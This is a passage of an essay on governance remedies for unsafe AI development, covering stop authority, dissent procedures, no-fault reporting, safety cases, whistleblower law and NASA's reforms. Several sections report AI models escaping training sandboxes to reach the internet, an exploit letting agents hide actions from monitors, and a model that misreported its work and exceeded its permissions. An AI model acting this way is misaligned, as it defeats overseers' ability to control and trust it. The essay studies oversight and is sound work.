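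The company can't fully avoid the problem by withholding an awkward result. Staff who filled in the survey will notice that no figures appeared, draw their own conclusions, and trust the next survey less. It would be better to decide whether to publish before running the survey, and to ask for reasons as well as opinions. If the 120 supporters say that new software now covers the old tests, the company can check whether it does. If they only point to recent launches that went well, the company should publish the result with a list of the tests that the shorter week leaves out.

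## Changing procedures, authority and legal protection

Publishing staff opinion changes a practice only if somebody acts on it. Other remedies can work even if nobody's beliefs change. A company can give someone the power to stop a test, make managers answer written objections, or hold back a model until its developers show it is safe. Legislators can protect employees who report problems to the authorities.

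Most of the long-run evidence on these remedies comes from aviation and spaceflight. AI companies introduced many of theirs in the second half of 2026, and much of the evidence on how well those work comes from the companies themselves.

### Who can stop a test

When OpenAI's on-call staff advised on 27 June that a test need not stop, it was unclear who could have overruled them. A company can remove that doubt by giving a named person stop authority, the power to halt a test or a launch without the agreement of those who want it to go ahead. This mainly addresses divided responsibility. It also helps against deadlines if the person works outside the product line, so that their pay and promotion don't depend on the launch. It helps much less with shifting standards, because the person may have got used to the practice along with everyone else.

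In 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee the power to delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. But in July 2026 it put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He also told staff that release cycles had "come down greatly", in a memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

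Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* points out that there is a case both for keeping a safety team separate from developers and for integrating the two. If a safety team joins at the end of development, other people have already made the important choices, as happened to the responsible-AI staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed. But a team that shares a boss with the developers is less able to check them. A company could avoid both problems by having safety researchers work alongside the developers and giving someone else the power to stop a launch.

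OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each large training run, and any one of them should be able to veto it.

Suppose that each of three reviewers would object to 60 per cent of unsafe runs and, by mistake, to 10 per cent of safe ones. If they judge independently, the company's rule for combining their votes makes a large difference:

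| Rule | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Two of three must object | 65 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Any one of three can veto | 94 per cent | 27 per cent |

Although the veto rule has serious drawbacks, it catches most of the unsafe runs. But three leaders who read the same summary and face the same deadline will tend to miss the same unsafe runs, so the second and third vetoes will add little.

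*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an earlier essay, proposes that a risky step should need approval from four groups, each with a "big red button" for emergencies. It claims that this would have prevented Challenger's final launch, which may be true, since Thiokol's engineers opposed that launch the night before. A veto would have been less likely to stop earlier flights, when most of the engineers had come to accept damaged seals.

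The choice of official also matters more when the job carries a veto. A chief executive who fills the job has a reason to prefer someone who will rarely use the veto, and a timid official may be less useful than a sharp critic who has no veto.

### How OpenAI's new rules fared in September

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the company's slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its model Astra might be capable of serious cyberattacks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company had also stopped its models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, and then assessed each piece of work before letting it resume.

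OpenAI also promised to centralise its response to incidents. Staff would follow one protocol for misaligned behaviour, with triggers based on severity, a list of the teams that must take part and clearer rules on who may pause work or approve a restart. This protocol directly addresses divided responsibility. The rule that teams should pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes also addresses shifting standards, because it leaves less room to dismiss an escape attempt as normal.

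The new rules were tested about a month later, on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped.

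This delay was far shorter than the one in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents had reached the internet, but it was still much longer than 30 minutes. The reviewer may have first thought the alert was harmless, or nobody may have wanted to be the one to stop an expensive run. The published accounts don't explain the delay, so we can't tell whether staff broke the rule or followed it in a way that isn't obvious from outside.

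OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its defences, and they found new ways to leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said it fixed the weaknesses before resuming on 1 October.

OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This speeds up only the last step, and most of the delay in September may have come earlier. The September guidelines also recommend pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. That would help when nobody responds, but not when someone looks at the alert and lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June.

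Outsiders have checked little of this. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack and estimated that its new monitoring would have caught the attack in time. This was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after studying that attack.

METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions, and estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal activity by OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators had not verified this and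 that they assessed the system as it stood by 21 July, so their findings describe OpenAI's starting point. ITPro reports that METR's next assessment will also cover monitoring. That assessment should be a better guide to whether the reforms have lasted.

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations during tests. In a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November it decided to delay training its next model, which suggests that it was still being cautious after the summer, though outsiders have only had employee-like access to check this since October.

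### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled in late September. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

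OpenAI's decision to block GPT-6.1 Astra is the best public evidence that its internal tests can stop a launch. After the sycophantic update of 2025, the company promised to block launches over problems such as deception even when other results looked good. It blocked Astra even though the model had become less inclined to give up on difficult tasks.

The decision was not a very demanding test of OpenAI's willingness to lose money, however, because customers would probably have disliked a model that misreported its work and ignored its instructions. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, so it already had a new product to sell. We would learn more from how it handled a model that customers loved but evaluators distrusted.

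### Objections that managers have to answer

Under a formal dissent procedure, an employee puts an objection in writing, a named manager has to reply with reasons by a deadline, and both documents go to whoever makes the final decision. This gives people who think speaking up is useless a reason to do it, and it stops a warning from getting lost as it passes up the hierarchy. It doesn't protect employees from retaliation, and it may expose them to more of it because their names are on the objections.

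NASA used a procedure of this kind in 2006. Its chief engineer and its chief safety officer both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could break off the fuel tank and damage the spacecraft. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, explaining that the danger was mainly to the vehicle because the crew could take refuge on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials recorded their objections but did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who disagreed and why he had gone ahead.

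Managers can also answer every objection without changing anything, and staff will soon notice if they do. American diplomats have had a formal Dissent Channel since 1971, but its messages seem to have rarely changed policy. An AI company should therefore count how many objections led to a longer test or a later launch.

A premortem makes criticism part of the job. Before a project starts, the leader asks everyone to imagine that it has failed badly and to write down why. People then read out their reasons in turn. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in 2007. Someone who would feel disloyal opposing the plan can still say how it might fail, because everyone has been asked to.

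If Ana's manager ran a premortem, perhaps eight of the ten evaluators would write "we only tested for a week". Reading the answers aloud would make their shared doubt common knowledge without anyone asking for opinions on the plan. A premortem therefore works well when staff misjudge what their colleagues think. It helps less if the company has already announced the launch date, or if staff are so frightened that they name only harmless technical reasons.

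The experimental evidence for premortems is thin. In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked students to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in more common ways, such as listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is useful if people were overconfident, but the study did not show that premortems led to safer decisions.

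### Reporting mistakes without punishment

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to this problem. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names and publishes what others can learn from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, never learns who wrote a routine report. The FAA had first tried to run a similar scheme itself, but pilots did not trust it. Someone who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually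 avoid a penalty if the FAA discovers the violation by other means.

Immunity can give people a reason to report their own mistakes. Suppose Ana runs a test on the wrong version of a model. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will find out, in which case she expects a penalty of 10 points. Her expected loss is 2 points if she keeps quiet and 10 if she confesses. If reporting brings immunity and she loses only 1 point in time and effort, she is better off reporting the mistake.

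NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received around two million reports since 1976, which is good evidence that people will use such a system if they trust it. The number of accidents it has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying also became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

No-fault reporting works best where responsibility is divided, because it collects facts scattered among many people. It is less suited to deliberate shortcuts. The aviation system gives no immunity for intentional violations, so a system with the same rule would not protect an evaluator who knowingly signs off an incomplete test. A company could offer wider immunity, but people might then use reports to excuse shortcuts they meant to repeat.

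In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish reports on misbehaviour by its models, starting with six cases, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company decides what to publish, and it had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders made them public. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

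These reports cover mistakes by models, not by people. In a statement quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI's research leaders promised to be "extremely forgiving" of mistakes staff make in good faith. They were defending the dismissal of three researchers, one of whom says that part of what OpenAI held against her was an honest mistake. Whoever is right, OpenAI's employees can't know in advance which mistakes will count as good faith, whereas pilots can look up the conditions for protection before they write a report.

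### Making the developer prove that a model is safe

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies this to developing a model as well as to deploying it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the method as new to AI but long established in other dangerous industries.

For Ana's company, the main claim might be that releasing a model won't give criminals much help with cyberattacks. The developers could support this by showing that the model can't carry out such attacks, or that its safeguards stop people from using it for them. Each claim needs evidence, so if the team skipped the test that would have supplied it, a reader can see that the evidence is missing, and the launch is delayed.

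This mainly remedies shifting standards, because four launches without a disaster would not fill the gap. It also helps Ana, who no longer has to prove that a model is dangerous to get time to test it.

The September guidelines also recommend that research leaders' performance reviews cover their safety cases and their response to incidents. That could change a manager's incentives. The manager with the $50,000 launch bonus could expect to come out $30,000 ahead by cutting the tests. If he could instead earn $40,000 for a safety case based on the full four weeks of tests, he would wait.

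The Indian Express reports that the guidelines did not cover the use or release of a finished model. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, but it is unclear how far they apply to the final tests before a launch, which Ana's team runs.

Safety cases can also miss dangers that their writers did not think of. thezvi considered OpenAI's guidelines a large improvement but worried that they rely on listing risks. thezvi also argued that a model's attempt to break a rule should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

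### What the law protects

Three measures protect, or would protect, people who report problems at AI companies:

| Measure | Who is covered | What they may report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 2026 |
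| The EU AI Act | People with a work-related connection to a developer, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the act | Reporting channel open since November 2025, with legal protection against retaliation from August 2026 |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (United States) | Current and former employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could allow theft, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A bill introduced in Congress in May 2025 |

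These laws address silence caused by fear. SB 53 also addresses silence caused by the belief that reporting is futile. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about their report.

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's own managers and colleagues with authority to investigate. It doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators, so its main protection doesn't cover conversations with outside researchers, like the ones that led to OpenAI's dismissals in October. The European channel accepts reports from anyone with a professional link to a developer, but protection from dismissal depends on the national laws of European countries, which probably do little to help an employee in San Francisco.

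Illinois' SB 315 requires audits of frontier developers from 2028, so it doesn't depend on an employee coming forward. An auditor could compare the tests a company planned with those it ran and find a gap that no single employee had noticed. The value of the audits will depend on who chooses the auditors, what standard they apply and how much they can publish.

### Shortcuts that are unwise but lawful

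Suppose Ana wants to report the one-week plan under SB 53. She evaluates models for dangerous abilities, so the act covers her. Whether it protects her report depends largely on her company's own rules.

The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework promises four weeks of testing, the one-week plan breaks the law and Ana may report it. If it promises only "appropriate" testing, she would struggle to show a breach. She could still report a specific and substantial danger, but it would have to come from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as roughly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. She would also need reasonable grounds for thinking that the danger exists, and the company has cut the tests that might have provided them.

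A developer therefore has a legal reason to make its promises vague or narrow. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with SB 53. The framework covers released models and only some risks from internal use, so a shortcut during an early training run might not breach it.

The federal bill comes closest to filling the gap, because it would protect someone who reports that a company failed to respond to a serious danger, even if the company broke no law. Ana would still need evidence of the danger. European whistleblower rules also cover conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without strictly breaking it, though it isn't clear that a short test would qualify.

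A company can still have to pay damages for a lawful shortcut if somebody gets hurt. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) discuss an American case from 1932 in *Catastrophic Liability*, about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found the owners careless because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. A court could likewise find an AI company careless for skipping a week of testing, even if every other AI company skips it too. That gives companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't protect Ana if she complains before anything has gone wrong.

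### NASA's reforms after Challenger

NASA had more outside pressure to reform than any AI company has faced. After the Challenger disaster, it redesigned the joints in the booster rockets and set up a safety office at headquarters that reported to the head of the agency. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Columbia broke up on its way home 16 days later, killing all seven astronauts. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that many of the conditions behind the Challenger disaster had returned.

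The original design standard did not allow debris to hit the shuttle. But foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable images, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked three times, through different routes, for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit, and managers turned the requests down or let them drop. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. One engineer wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. NASA was also trying to finish a section of the space station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

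The new safety office had not prevented any of this, because it had little direct authority over the shuttle programme. The board wrote of "a silent safety program". NASA had appointed safety staff at its centres to raise concerns, but they were not independent enough, because they depended on the programmes they oversaw for much of their funding.

The board therefore recommended that a separate technical authority, with its own funding, decide whether to waive any of the shuttle's technical requirements, so that the programme's managers could no longer grant themselves waivers. NASA created a version of this authority, and the formal objections to the Discovery launch in 2006 suggest that people had become more willing to dissent.

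The shuttle flew 22 more missions, all safely, before it retired in 2011. That is only weak evidence that the second set of reforms worked better than the first. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row is about two in three.

This history is awkward for AI companies because NASA's first reforms appeared to succeed for a long time, and similar problems became fully visible only after 17 years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reforms are a few months old and date from a period of intense publicity, lawsuits and public promises. It is much harder to know whether staff will still pause a run within 30 minutes after two quiet years.

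### Does more procedure only produce more paperwork?

In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger and left about 40 per cent of the hazards open. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that people had already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

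Kroll and colleagues think AI companies carry out "risk-reduction rituals" without evidence that these make anything safer. Kierans and colleagues cite research describing how Japan's nuclear industry habitually overlooked uncomfortable knowledge before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, while formal procedures continued. David Robinson, who helped write OpenAI's safety rules, now wants people to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*.

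Paperwork also takes time from testing. If Ana's team has five working days for testing and spends two of them writing a safety case, it loses 40 per cent of its testing time. A company that adds a safety case without moving the launch date may well make its models less safe.

But the objection is much stronger against documents than against authority. In 2003 NASA had procedures but no safety office that could insist on pictures of Columbia's wing. Culture is also hard to change directly, and employees judge it partly by what happens to people who use the procedures. If a manager delays a launch because of a junior evaluator's written objection, the rest of the team sees that objections can change decisions, which a statement of values could not have shown them.

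A company can reduce the risk that its safety procedures become a formality by deciding in advance what result would stop a launch and who will stop it. It can also review its past safety cases. If 20 in a row supported launching on the planned date, either all 20 models were ready on time or the people writing the safety cases knew which conclusion was expected.
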